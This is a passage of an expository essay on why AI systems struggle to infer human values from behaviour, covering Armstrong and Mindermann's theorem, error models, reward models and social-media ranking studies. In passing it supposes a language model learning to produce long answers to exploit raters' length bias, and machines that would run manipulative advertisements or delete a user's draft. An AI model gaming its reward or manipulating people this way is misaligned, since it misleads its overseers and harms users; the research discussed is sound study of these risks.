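A list of Mira's lapses would partly reflect the culture, and even the mood, of whoever drew the line between her values and her lapses. In studies that the paper reviews, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paper's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts values from behaviour and haven't found one.

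### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasts of AI progress, objected on LessWrong that these arguments don't show what the razor would select. He challenged Armstrong and Mindermann to refute the hypothesis that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The shortest program for Mira's behaviour might consist of descriptions of what she wants and of her muddled way of pursuing it. Each degenerate pair contains π, and the shortest way to write π would then be p(R). A degenerate pair would therefore contain the intended pair plus something extra, making it slightly longer.

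A slight difference in complexity may be enough to favour the intended pair over a degenerate one. If the wrapping adds 20 bits, the usual prior favours the intended pair by about a million to one. This is consistent with the theorem that the degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the minimum.

Kokotajlo then answered each argument for the conjecture. He said that the intended pair is complex, but so is the policy, since a human brain produced it, and only the difference in complexity matters. He agreed that the pair contains more information than the policy, but he thought that any way of generating something contains more information than the thing generated. He compared the long search to that of physicists, who haven't finished theirs either, and said that nobody takes this as evidence against Occam's razor.

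Kokotajlo extended the comparison with physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws and E its whole history, so that L(C) = E. One could propose that the initial conditions were an empty void and that the only law is "E happens". This is about as simple as the simplest way of producing E, just as the degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest way of producing π. Kokotajlo wrote that if the argument worked for Mira, it would also work against finding the laws of nature, and few philosophers of science would accept that. The split between laws and conditions also matters in practice, because it affects what a theory implies about events that didn't happen. The void theory implies that if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, history would have been the same and no missiles would have been launched.

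Armstrong replied in the comments, agreeing that the claims about degenerate pairs had much stronger formal support than those about the intended pair. He said that two bits of information would rule out all three degenerate pairs, so they did not worry him in themselves, but that others almost as bad would take their place. By the time someone had added enough information to exclude those, he argued, they would have specified the right pair by hand.

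Armstrong defended the information argument with a comparison to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture of Mira's behaviour. Another unpacks into the same picture plus a very detailed one showing how far each of her acts falls short. The second file must be larger, unless some short rule derives the second picture from the first. Kokotajlo replied that this begged the question, because such a rule would exist if his hypothesis were true. Armstrong agreed that the rule might exist, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it.

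That evidence is weak. One candidate for the rule is "find the shortest program that produces this behaviour, and read off its two parts". This rule is short, but no general method exists for finding shortest programs, and nobody has a complete record of anyone's policy to start from. People would therefore have failed to carry it out whether or not Kokotajlo was right.

### The contrast with physics

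Armstrong's answer to the comparison with physics is stronger. Another of his posts, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories agree on every prediction, so no observation could support Einstein's over the other. Occam's razor favours Einstein's, but an engineer could use either. Two theories of Mira's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but they can still lead a machine to opposite actions, depending on which one it uses.

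This also answers Kokotajlo's objection about the reversed pair. He argued that any theory has a twin with two reversals that cancel out, so if the razor can't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), it should be useless everywhere. In physics the twin does no harm, because scientists use the whole theory and the reversals cancel each time. But a machine that serves Mira keeps only the reward function and discards the planner, so the reversals no longer cancel.

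The question about the launch codes is harder to answer in this way, because it requires changing the conditions while keeping the laws. But as another commenter pointed out, physicists have seen the same laws act on countless different conditions, across laboratories and from one moment to the next. Mira's planner has only ever acted on one reward function, and nobody can give her other values and watch how she pursues them.

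Kokotajlo's reply succeeds against one part of the paper. Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair, and their conjecture remains unproved. The reply doesn't affect Theorem 1 or the regret bound, since neither involves simplicity. It also doesn't rule out the reversed pair, even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and the shortest program for Mira's behaviour contains her wants and her way of choosing. If her planner ends by picking the highest-scoring option, then changing "highest" to "lowest" and flipping the signs in her reward function gives a program of about the same length. Which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language, which should have no bearing on Mira's welfare.

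Kokotajlo suggested that a prior might do better if it also penalised slow programs. An appendix to the paper sketches a proof that the degenerate pairs remain among the best under such a prior, though for two of them the planner must be able to read the program that computes the reward. The sketch does not establish whether the intended pair is simpler still. The reversed pair takes hardly any longer to run than the original.

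Kokotajlo did not believe his own hypothesis. He expected a better theory of the brain to explain behaviour by many components, with no obvious division into two. People would then have to argue about which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on, and he thought they might settle this on philosophical grounds. So even on his view, simplicity alone would not settle what to maximise.

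### Why better prediction does not help

Collecting more data and building a better model of Mira would not help, because the theorem already assumes a perfect model. Every compatible pair predicts the same actions in every situation, so nothing she does can make one more probable relative to another. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts his aim with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats people as having beliefs and desires because this makes them easier to predict. Armstrong wants to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and the simplest account that predicts well may be useless for that.

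Mira says that she wishes she hadn't eaten the cake, but this doesn't settle what she wants, because speaking is an action and her policy already includes it. She could still want nothing, since the indifferent planner returns her words along with her other actions. Under the reversed pair, her words are one more perverse choice. To use them as evidence of her values, the observer must assume that she usually means what she says about those values. This assumption is very plausible, but the observer can't derive it from the record of her behaviour.

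Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a statistical version of this result for a person who learns by trial and error. Suppose Mira chooses between two bakeries. One sells a good cake 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but she fails to notice one good cake in five, so she notices a good cake 72 and 40 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in another town the true figures are 72 and 40. Someone there with perfect perception, the same initial beliefs and the same way of choosing would produce exactly the same pattern of visits. An observer who sees only which bakery she enters therefore learns nothing about which of the two people she is, however long the observer watches.

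Biechy and colleagues also describe an experiment that separates some biased people from unbiased ones. The observer secretly makes a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with strong enough confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about options she already believes in, keeps going back. If the person is confident enough at the start, the observer can identify the bias with as small an error as he likes after a finite run of failures. But the observer would learn nothing from this test about Mira's fixed habit of missing good cakes, because she registers every failure correctly, as an unbiased person does.

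Even the successful test works only because the observer has decided beforehand what an unbiased person would perceive. Mira makes a mistake about one good cake in five if "a good cake" means one that meets the baker's standard, but if it means a cake she enjoys, she may make no mistakes and just have a different standard from the baker's.

Economists face the same trade-off when they estimate beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one application in which researchers assume that a serving player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, then infer the player's beliefs. In others, they assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer the rewards. We cannot tell from good predictions whether it was right to fix the rewards or the beliefs.

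The problem is more serious when the machine can influence the person it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider advertisements that manipulate people into buying something. Suppose Mira sees one and then buys cake every day. In one compatible pair, she is rational throughout and has a real desire for cake that takes effect whenever she has seen the advertisement. In another, which predicts the same purchases, her values are unchanged and the purchases result from interference. A machine that assigns the first account a low probability may still run the advertisement if the desire it creates is easy enough to satisfy and does little damage to her other values.

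### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake or a value, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently have some. A friend who sees Mira take the cake and then complain about it will probably call the choice a lapse, and most of her other friends would agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

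A single assumption of this kind can rule out several accounts of a person's values. Suppose the observer assumes that whatever Mira regrets the next morning was a mistake by her own values. This excludes the zero reward, under which nothing could be a mistake, and R_π, under which she never makes one. It also excludes a reversed account in which the eight evenings were successes. But it doesn't determine how much better leaving the cake would have been, and it provides no information about the things she never regrets.

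Looking inside Alice's head would still require such assumptions. In the poker example, one version of Alice runs a program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good. The other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. Someone reading the programs could tell the two apart only if they trusted that a variable named "probability of winning" stood for that probability. A brain has no labelled variables, so an observer would first have to decide which brain activity represents winning and which represents wanting.

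Armstrong's post on the information argument suggests a shortcut. If an AI already understood human concepts, its designers might give it psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true. Good prediction could help here, because a machine that predicts people well can also predict which acts they would call lapses. The designers would still be choosing to treat those judgements as authoritative, and they would have to decide whose judgements to use when Mira's friends disagree with her doctor.

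*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from the theorem, that one must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from cases in which the rewards are known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people start out making mistakes and improve with practice, and proves that some methods then come with guarantees. Schwarzer and colleagues instead learn the model by training a system on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward. On simulated robot tasks, the system infers the goal even from very poor demonstrations, about as accurately as the demonstrations allow.

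In those tasks the experimenters knew the correct reward because they had set it. For Mira, someone would have to collect examples of people whose values were already known and label each one. A comment on Armstrong's post about the angels shows how much the labels matter. One labeller might record that a man who drinks coffee every morning would rather do without it but can't wake up otherwise. By similar reasoning, another might record that a man who has never tried heroin really wants it and is making a mistake by abstaining, because he would seek it out once he had tried it. Both men's behaviour fits either kind of label, and a system trained on the heroin label would try to correct the man's abstinence.

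## Can a model of human error make the inference work?

Researchers sometimes supply a normative assumption through labelled examples, but more often through a formula for the mistakes people make. If the formula is right, an observer can correct for Mira's mistakes and infer her values from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns observers who assume nothing about the planner. But nobody has a perfect formula, so we need to know how wrong it can be before the inferred values become useless.

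### Noisy rationality

The most common formula assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Under *noisy rationality*, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where Q is the value of an action, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β measures how reliable the person is. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. Cao and colleagues used a formula of the same shape for an agent who likes variety and makes no mistakes. Here, Mira makes a mistake whenever she takes the option with the lower value.

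She ate the cake on eight evenings out of ten. If we divide the probability of eating it by the probability of leaving it, the sum cancels:

0.8 / 0.2 = exp(β[Q(eat) − Q(leave)]).

With β = 1, the model estimates that eating the cake is better for her by ln 4, or about 1.39. The calculation doesn't include her complaints the next morning, and it counts the two evenings when she left the cake as her mistakes. A larger β shrinks the estimated advantage (to 0.69 for β = 2) but never reverses it. More data doesn't reverse it either. If she eats cake on 800 of 1,000 evenings, the estimate with β = 1 is still 1.39, with a smaller margin of error.

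The assumption is still useful because it excludes the reversed reward function, under which she would usually leave the cake, and the zero reward, under which she would eat it half the time. It also allows for occasional mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the assumption has worked well in many applications, but they also list systematic biases it leaves out, such as short-sightedness and optimism.

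Noisy rationality describes random slips, which become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. If Mira values her health, her lapses don't fit this model, because they are more common than her successes and all go the same way.

The formula can mislead even when nobody is tempted. Suppose Mira chooses between cake and fruit, and again takes the cake eight times in ten. Then a second, identical slice is added. She has no reason to change her habits, so she now takes each slice four times in ten and the fruit twice. An observer who treats the slices as separate options will compare 0.4 with 0.2 and conclude that she values cake above fruit by ln 2, or 0.69, which is half the ln 4, or 1.39, inferred from her earlier choices.

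### The same formula in language models

Developers of chatbots rely on noisy rationality when they train language models on human judgements. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers then train a second network, called a *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. They adjust the network until the raters' choices are as probable as possible under

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

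This is the formula above with two options and β = 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after the two who published it in 1952. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. The raters' choices correspond to Mira's evenings, and the score to her reward.

Scores inferred from raters' choices have the same weakness. Suppose raters who can't check a calculation choose the longer of two answers seven times in ten, even when it is wrong. The longer, wrong answer then scores higher than the shorter, correct one by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Hiring more raters with the same habit only makes the estimate of that difference more precise. The next stage of training may make the problem worse, because a language model trained to earn high scores may write long answers nearly every time, although the raters favoured length only seven times in ten.

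Another problem is that pooling different people's choices hides how strong their preferences are. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A because it is slightly wittier, and 40 prefer B because A insults them. A scores higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The formula treats the vote as if one person had wavered between two options of similar value, so the score would be the same if the 40 had objected only mildly.

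Developers can check some of what the formula implies. If raters choose A over B four times in five, and B over C four times in five, the odds of 4 to 1 should multiply to 16 to 1, so raters should choose A over C sixteen times in seventeen. If they do so only 70 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits their choices. But the check can't show that choices which fit the formula are mistaken. For example, if raters are biased towards length, and the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the difference in length, the odds multiply as the formula requires, even though the score measures only length.

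### The easy goal inference problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that better data would not remove this difficulty. In what he called the *easy goal inference problem*, an observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". The problem is easy only compared with the real one, where data are incomplete and computing power is limited. Christiano considered it wide open, and thought it would be very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

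Christiano's argument depends on what the machine is for. If it only has to perform as well as a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better, and a perfect model reproduces everything the expert does, including the mistakes. To do better than Mira, the machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her policy to keep and which to discard. This is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

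Ordinary machine learning can't supply the error model, because it selects models only for how well they predict. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out a short and obvious assumption that would do instead, but Christiano expected a description of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete description of human behaviour. He argued that human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so people are not rational agents with some noise added. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thought it would most likely be something like reproductive success rather than the human values people wanted to infer. He also thought cognitive science might show that there is no definite answer to what the brain optimises.

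He made an exception for narrow tasks. When people drive from one place to another, they behave roughly rationally, and a simple error model is roughly right. A driver who misses a turning almost never wanted to miss it, so an observer needs little theory to call it a mistake. Designing a city or running a company is different because the consequences spread into many parts of life, and people disagree about which decisions were errors.

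Mira's situation in the kitchen falls somewhere between the two. It is as narrow as a car journey, but her friends and her doctor may disagree about whether the cake is a mistake.

### Building in temptation and false beliefs

A more ambitious error model could describe particular biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added false beliefs and temptation to a model of noisy rationality, then inferred a person's biases and preferences together.

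Their model of temptation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k measures how much delay matters. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, until the thirtieth day arrives and she takes the $100.

Mira may be doing the same. Let c be her pleasure in eating cake and h her displeasure at being tired the next morning, and let each step be half a day. In the evening, the cake's advantage is c − h/(1 + k). In the morning, both the cake and the tiredness are one step further away, so the advantage is c/(1 + k) − h/(1 + 2k). Suppose that on some mornings a friend asks her to decide about that evening's cake and holds her to her decision. She chooses cake on 40 per cent of those mornings, although she eats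 it on 80 per cent of the evenings when she decides at the time.

If β and k are both 1, these frequencies give two equations:

c − h/2 = ln 4 = 1.39
c/2 − h/3 = ln(2/3) = −0.41

The solution is c = 8.0 and h = 13.2. When both count in full, the cake leaves her 5.2 worse off, whereas plain noisy rationality implied that it left her 1.39 better off. The result doesn't depend much on k. She loses 5.1 with k = 2 and 6.6 with k = ½.

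This result depends on the assumption that Mira's real values are the undiscounted ones. Another observer might assume that in the morning, just after breakfast, she forgets how much she enjoys cake, so her morning decisions would be the mistakes. That model can fit the same two frequencies, and a machine that used it would bring her cake.

Evans and colleagues tested their method on drawings of people walking through a small town. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Their program attributes this either to a lot of random noise or to a failure to foresee temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them as she passed. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may have been heading for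 a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

In another set of drawings, one person goes to a donut shop twice and to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts, and had to treat the café visit as noise.

The researchers checked these inferences against human judgements. They showed 120 people the walks of Alice or Beth, along with evidence that the walker liked the café. These people gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned temptation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence. The program and the people agreed on the three best kinds of explanation, though both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. When 50 people saw the three visits, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin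 of error was 7 points, so this is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the idea that people simply assume someone values most what she chooses most, since most of them would then have said donuts.

People's judgements were the only available standard, because a figure in a drawing has no real preferences to check the program's inferences against. Evans and colleagues listed finding a different standard as a priority for later work. For now, agreement with human judges shows that the program's normative assumptions about temptation match theirs, which may be all that a designer wants from it.

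### Learning the errors from data

People have many biases besides these, and a machine that corrects for the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects to finish it in two weeks and misses the deadline. She has underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. A machine that drew this conclusion could delete her draft so that she can write it again.

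Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, because it still allows the reversed account of a person's values.

They tried two ways of ruling out the reversed account. In one, they pushed the network towards optimal planning, on the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. In the other, they trained the network on tasks in which the person's rewards were known, until it reproduced the person's behaviour. Then they held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in the remaining tasks until the predicted behaviour matched the person's.

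These experiments used simulated people walking on a grid. Some gave in to temptation, some planned around it, some misjudged risks and some could see only nearby rewards. Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that inaccuracy harmed the inferences far more than learning the planner improved them. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

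The later success of Schwarzer and colleagues with labelled behaviour suggests that this failure was partly due to engineering. But their method also needs known rewards, and nobody has those for Mira. Rohin Shah also came to doubt the reason for the project. He told the podcast AXRP (2020) that he no longer agreed with his earlier view, which was that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and so the main task was to give it the right one.

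### How much does a wrong model distort the answer?

If every practical model of human error is wrong, designers need to know how much harm the models' mistakes do. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (writing as jsteinhardt, 2018) calls a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data. His example is a straight line fitted to a curve. More data won't make the line fit, and its slope will depend on which part of the curve the data came from.

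The danger is greater when the quantity of interest is hidden. In his example, a company infers people's tastes in drinks from what they buy, but has no record of the weather, and people want cold drinks on hot days. The model may attribute the changes in what people buy to something else that varies with the temperature, or it may treat them as noise and estimate that people hardly care which drink they get. Either way it can predict sales fairly well, but the variable the company calls "utility" need not correspond to anyone's utility.

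Steinhardt suggested testing such models by their predictions in many counterfactual situations, not just the one that produced the data. This would show that the drinks model is wrong as soon as someone applied it to a colder town, but it would not rule out a reversed account of Mira, because that account makes the right prediction in every situation.

Using the wrong model of human error can harm the inference more than the errors do. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases, and inferred their rewards first with the correct model of each bias and then with a model of noisy rationality. With the correct model, some biases made the inference harder and others made it easier. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more harm than any correctly modelled bias. In one example, a person can see only four steps ahead and walks to a nearby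 reward without noticing another one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

That is a large error in the model, but smaller ones are harder to judge. Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards. They measured the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable her actions are under her real policy than under the model, and it is zero when the two agree.

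Hong and colleagues first show that an almost perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour can still lead to a large error about what that person values. Suppose Mira can cut a slice of any weight, and the observer assumes that people who like cake more cut bigger slices. She cuts several large ones, but she doesn't much like cake. She is drawn to those exact weights, down to a tiny fraction of a gram. Each weight is her most likely choice, but the range around it is so narrow that she has almost no chance of cutting a slice within it. The observer's model is therefore almost perfectly accurate about her, yet the observer wrongly concludes that she loves cake. Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any set of observations, any assumed model and any level of accuracy short of perfection, provided that actions can vary continuously. The squared error in the inferred reward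 is more than half the largest possible.

A person with quirks at precisely the recorded weights would be an extraordinary coincidence, as they point out. They also prove a more hopeful result, which requires choices to depend smoothly on values. Roughly, if an action loses appeal as some reward increases, it must not regain that appeal as the reward increases further. The expected squared error is then at most

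(2/κ) × the KL divergence,

where κ measures how sharply the person's choices respond to her values. Halving the model's divergence halves this limit. The condition is plausible for many biases, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The researchers tested the hopeful result with simulated biases and then with people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the volunteers and treated its policy as the true human policy. They then tried to infer the pad's position, starting with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually changing it into the imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved, and small errors in the model never led to terrible estimates.

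This is good evidence about the landing pad, whose position is a single number. Hong and colleagues also assumed that perfect knowledge of the policy would determine the reward uniquely, to study misspecification separately from ambiguity. Mira's values involve many numbers, and her policy doesn't determine them.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate approached the question more generally in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), which describes a framework for finding exactly which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers perfect optimality, noisy rationality and a model in which people maximise entropy as well as reward, and treats all three as far too simple for real people. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024)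 concludes that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

Some errors are harmless. An observer who assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2 will misjudge all Mira's rewards by the same factor but still rank her options correctly. A small mistake about her patience can be much worse. Suppose Mira is indifferent between keeping 99 units of reward tonight and giving them up for a benefit of b every day from tomorrow. With a discount factor γ, the daily benefit is worth bγ/(1 − γ) in total. If γ is 0.99, b must be 1. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.98 will calculate that b is about 2. An error of 0.01 in γ therefore doubles the inferred value of the benefit, and a machine might then make her give up far too much for a similar one.

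This example also shows how the two lines of research can both be right. Hong and colleagues prove that when a person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the difference. But the constant of proportionality includes 1/[(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)], where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors, and this factor is 5,000 when they are 0.98 and 0.99. The inferred reward improves steadily as the model improves, but for a person who plans far ahead, the model may have to be extremely accurate before the guarantee is useful.

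Inferring preferences from some decisions requires fewer assumptions about human error. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines yes-or-no choices made under uncertainty, where a person's preferences determine how she weighs one kind of mistake against another. Suppose Mira must decide whether to throw away a cake that may have gone off. If eating a bad cake is nine times as bad for her as wasting a good one, she should throw it away when the chance that it is bad exceeds one in ten. An observer can infer this ratio from her decisions about doubtful cakes, because they change near that threshold, but not from her decisions about cakes that are obviously fresh or mouldy. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, and that it can make exact identification possible even when the person does not decide optimally. The result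 covers a single trade-off in isolated decisions, so it is less useful for inferring preferences from plans that unfold over years.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a large scale. Their algorithms predict which posts a user will click on, reply to or look at for a long time, and show more of those posts. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement. In effect, the companies treat engagement as a sign that people want to see a post, much as noisy rationality treats eating cake as a sign that Mira is better off with it.

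Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, tested this assumption on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed the user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it. They compared each user's answers about the two sets and didn't assign people to different feeds. They also didn't compare the answers with the user's clicks. The evidence that the algorithm increases engagement comes from Twitter's internal experiments, in which it led people to spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did.

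The researchers measured differences between the two sets in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted its political tweets less (0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (0.24), and they left users with a worse opinion of those opponents (0.17).

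Engagement evidently carries some information about what people want, since the overall difference favoured the algorithm. But the advantage is tiny for a system designed to personalise each user's feed, and it disappears for politics. The differences in stated preference are also small, and they come from a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The study measured reactions to individual tweets, so it doesn't show that the algorithm had a lasting effect on anyone's attitudes.

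One remedy is to ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that the user had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But the reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The chosen tweets showed less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side.

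Stated preferences can therefore be mistaken too, or at least people might not endorse them on reflection. Economists have traditionally distrusted them because they may not predict behaviour, and because people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Users who answered questions about twenty tweets in a row may also have grown tired. The simulation had so few tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, that it could hardly have found many civil ones from the other side, even if users would have welcomed them. A designer can't learn from the result whether a wish to avoid one's opponents is a value or a bias, so someone has to decide that, as with Mira's regret.

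A more recent study suggests that designers should at least distinguish between kinds of engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked them how important they considered each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match the values they professed, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

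The users' behaviour offers a possible explanation. Posts that they liked or shared generally matched their values. Posts that they replied to showed almost no correlation with their values, and a slightly negative one for Democrats (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement had counted as a like, replies at that weight would have made up about two thirds of the weighted total. An algorithm that counts an angry reply as interest will show the user more posts to be angry about, and so collect more replies. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. They also inferred that people reply to object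 from the values in the posts, without asking people why they had replied.

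## Do people have values definite enough to be inferred?

An algorithm that treats angry replies as a sign of interest is wrong about its users, and an observer who mistakes Mira's lapses for a love of cake may be wrong about her. Both claims assume that the people involved have definite values. The discussion so far has assumed that Mira has a reward function, and that missing data, an unknown planner or a bad model of her mistakes hides it. But tailcalled remarks that people may not have values at all, in which case an observer with perfect data and a perfect theory of error might still find no such function.

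### What it could mean to lack definite values

Someone who doubts that values exist could mean that people have none. "Mira values her health" would then describe nothing about her, and any reward function a machine assigned her would be made up. The machine could still predict what she does in the evenings, since that requires only her policy, but she would have no values for it to serve.

The doubter could also mean that Mira has values but no unique function describes them. Several functions would then fit everything about her equally well, including what goes on in her brain and what she would say after a year of reflection, so there would be no further fact for evidence to reveal. This differs from a lack of identifiability, where one function is correct but the observer can't tell which. A machine could still use the set S of functions that fit her, counting option x as better for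 her than option y whenever R(x) > R(y) for every R in S. Where the functions disagree, it has no ranking to follow.

Mira's values may instead be settled in some matters and open in others. She prefers fresh cake to mouldy cake and would rather not have toothache, but she may never have decided how many slices of cake are worth one tired morning. An observer could try to infer the settled values with the methods already described, which would have the same problems as before. Where her values are open, a machine would have to leave the decision to her or make it for her, and asking her might create a value she didn't have before. On this view too, more than one function describes her, but those functions agree about enough to be useful.

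### Prices that contradict choices

If people have definite values, two ways of measuring them should rank options in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was nearly safe, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other offered a larger prize but was less likely to win, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

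In their first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The answers for six pairs, all of them hypothetical, came out like this:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
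| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Most students who chose a safe bet later put a higher price on the long shot they had turned down, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. They rated their preferences as strongly when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent.

An observer who assumes noisy rationality would draw very different conclusions from the two tasks. The students chose the safe bet 51 per cent of the time, so with β = 1 the observer would infer that its utility is higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04. The students priced the long shot higher 88.4 per cent of the time. If the observer treats each comparison of prices as a choice, the same formula gives the long shot the higher utility, by ln(88.4/11.6), or 2.03.

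Could the students have had a definite preference and made careless slips in reporting it? Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what that would imply. Let p be the probability that a student really prefers the safe bet, and let each task have its own error rate. Write a and b for the top row of the table and c and d for the bottom row. The error rates then cancel out of the ratio

(ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)] = p(1 − p).

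The right-hand side can't exceed ¼, which it reaches when p is ½. The ratio in the table is about 0.29, so no value of p fits. The ratio also exceeded ¼ in their two other experiments.

In one of those experiments, 66 students gave the highest price they would pay for a bet they didn't own. People ask more for what they own than they would pay for it, and this had inflated the prices of the long shots. With buying prices, reversals of the expected kind fell to 27 per cent of all answers, while reversals in the other direction rose to 13 per cent. The remaining experiment used real money and a roulette wheel. The 14 students each made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last answer counted. Six of them always reversed when they had chosen the safe bet, and five sometimes did.

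Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a man who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. The safe bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and the long shot offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he finally priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have lost 150 points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

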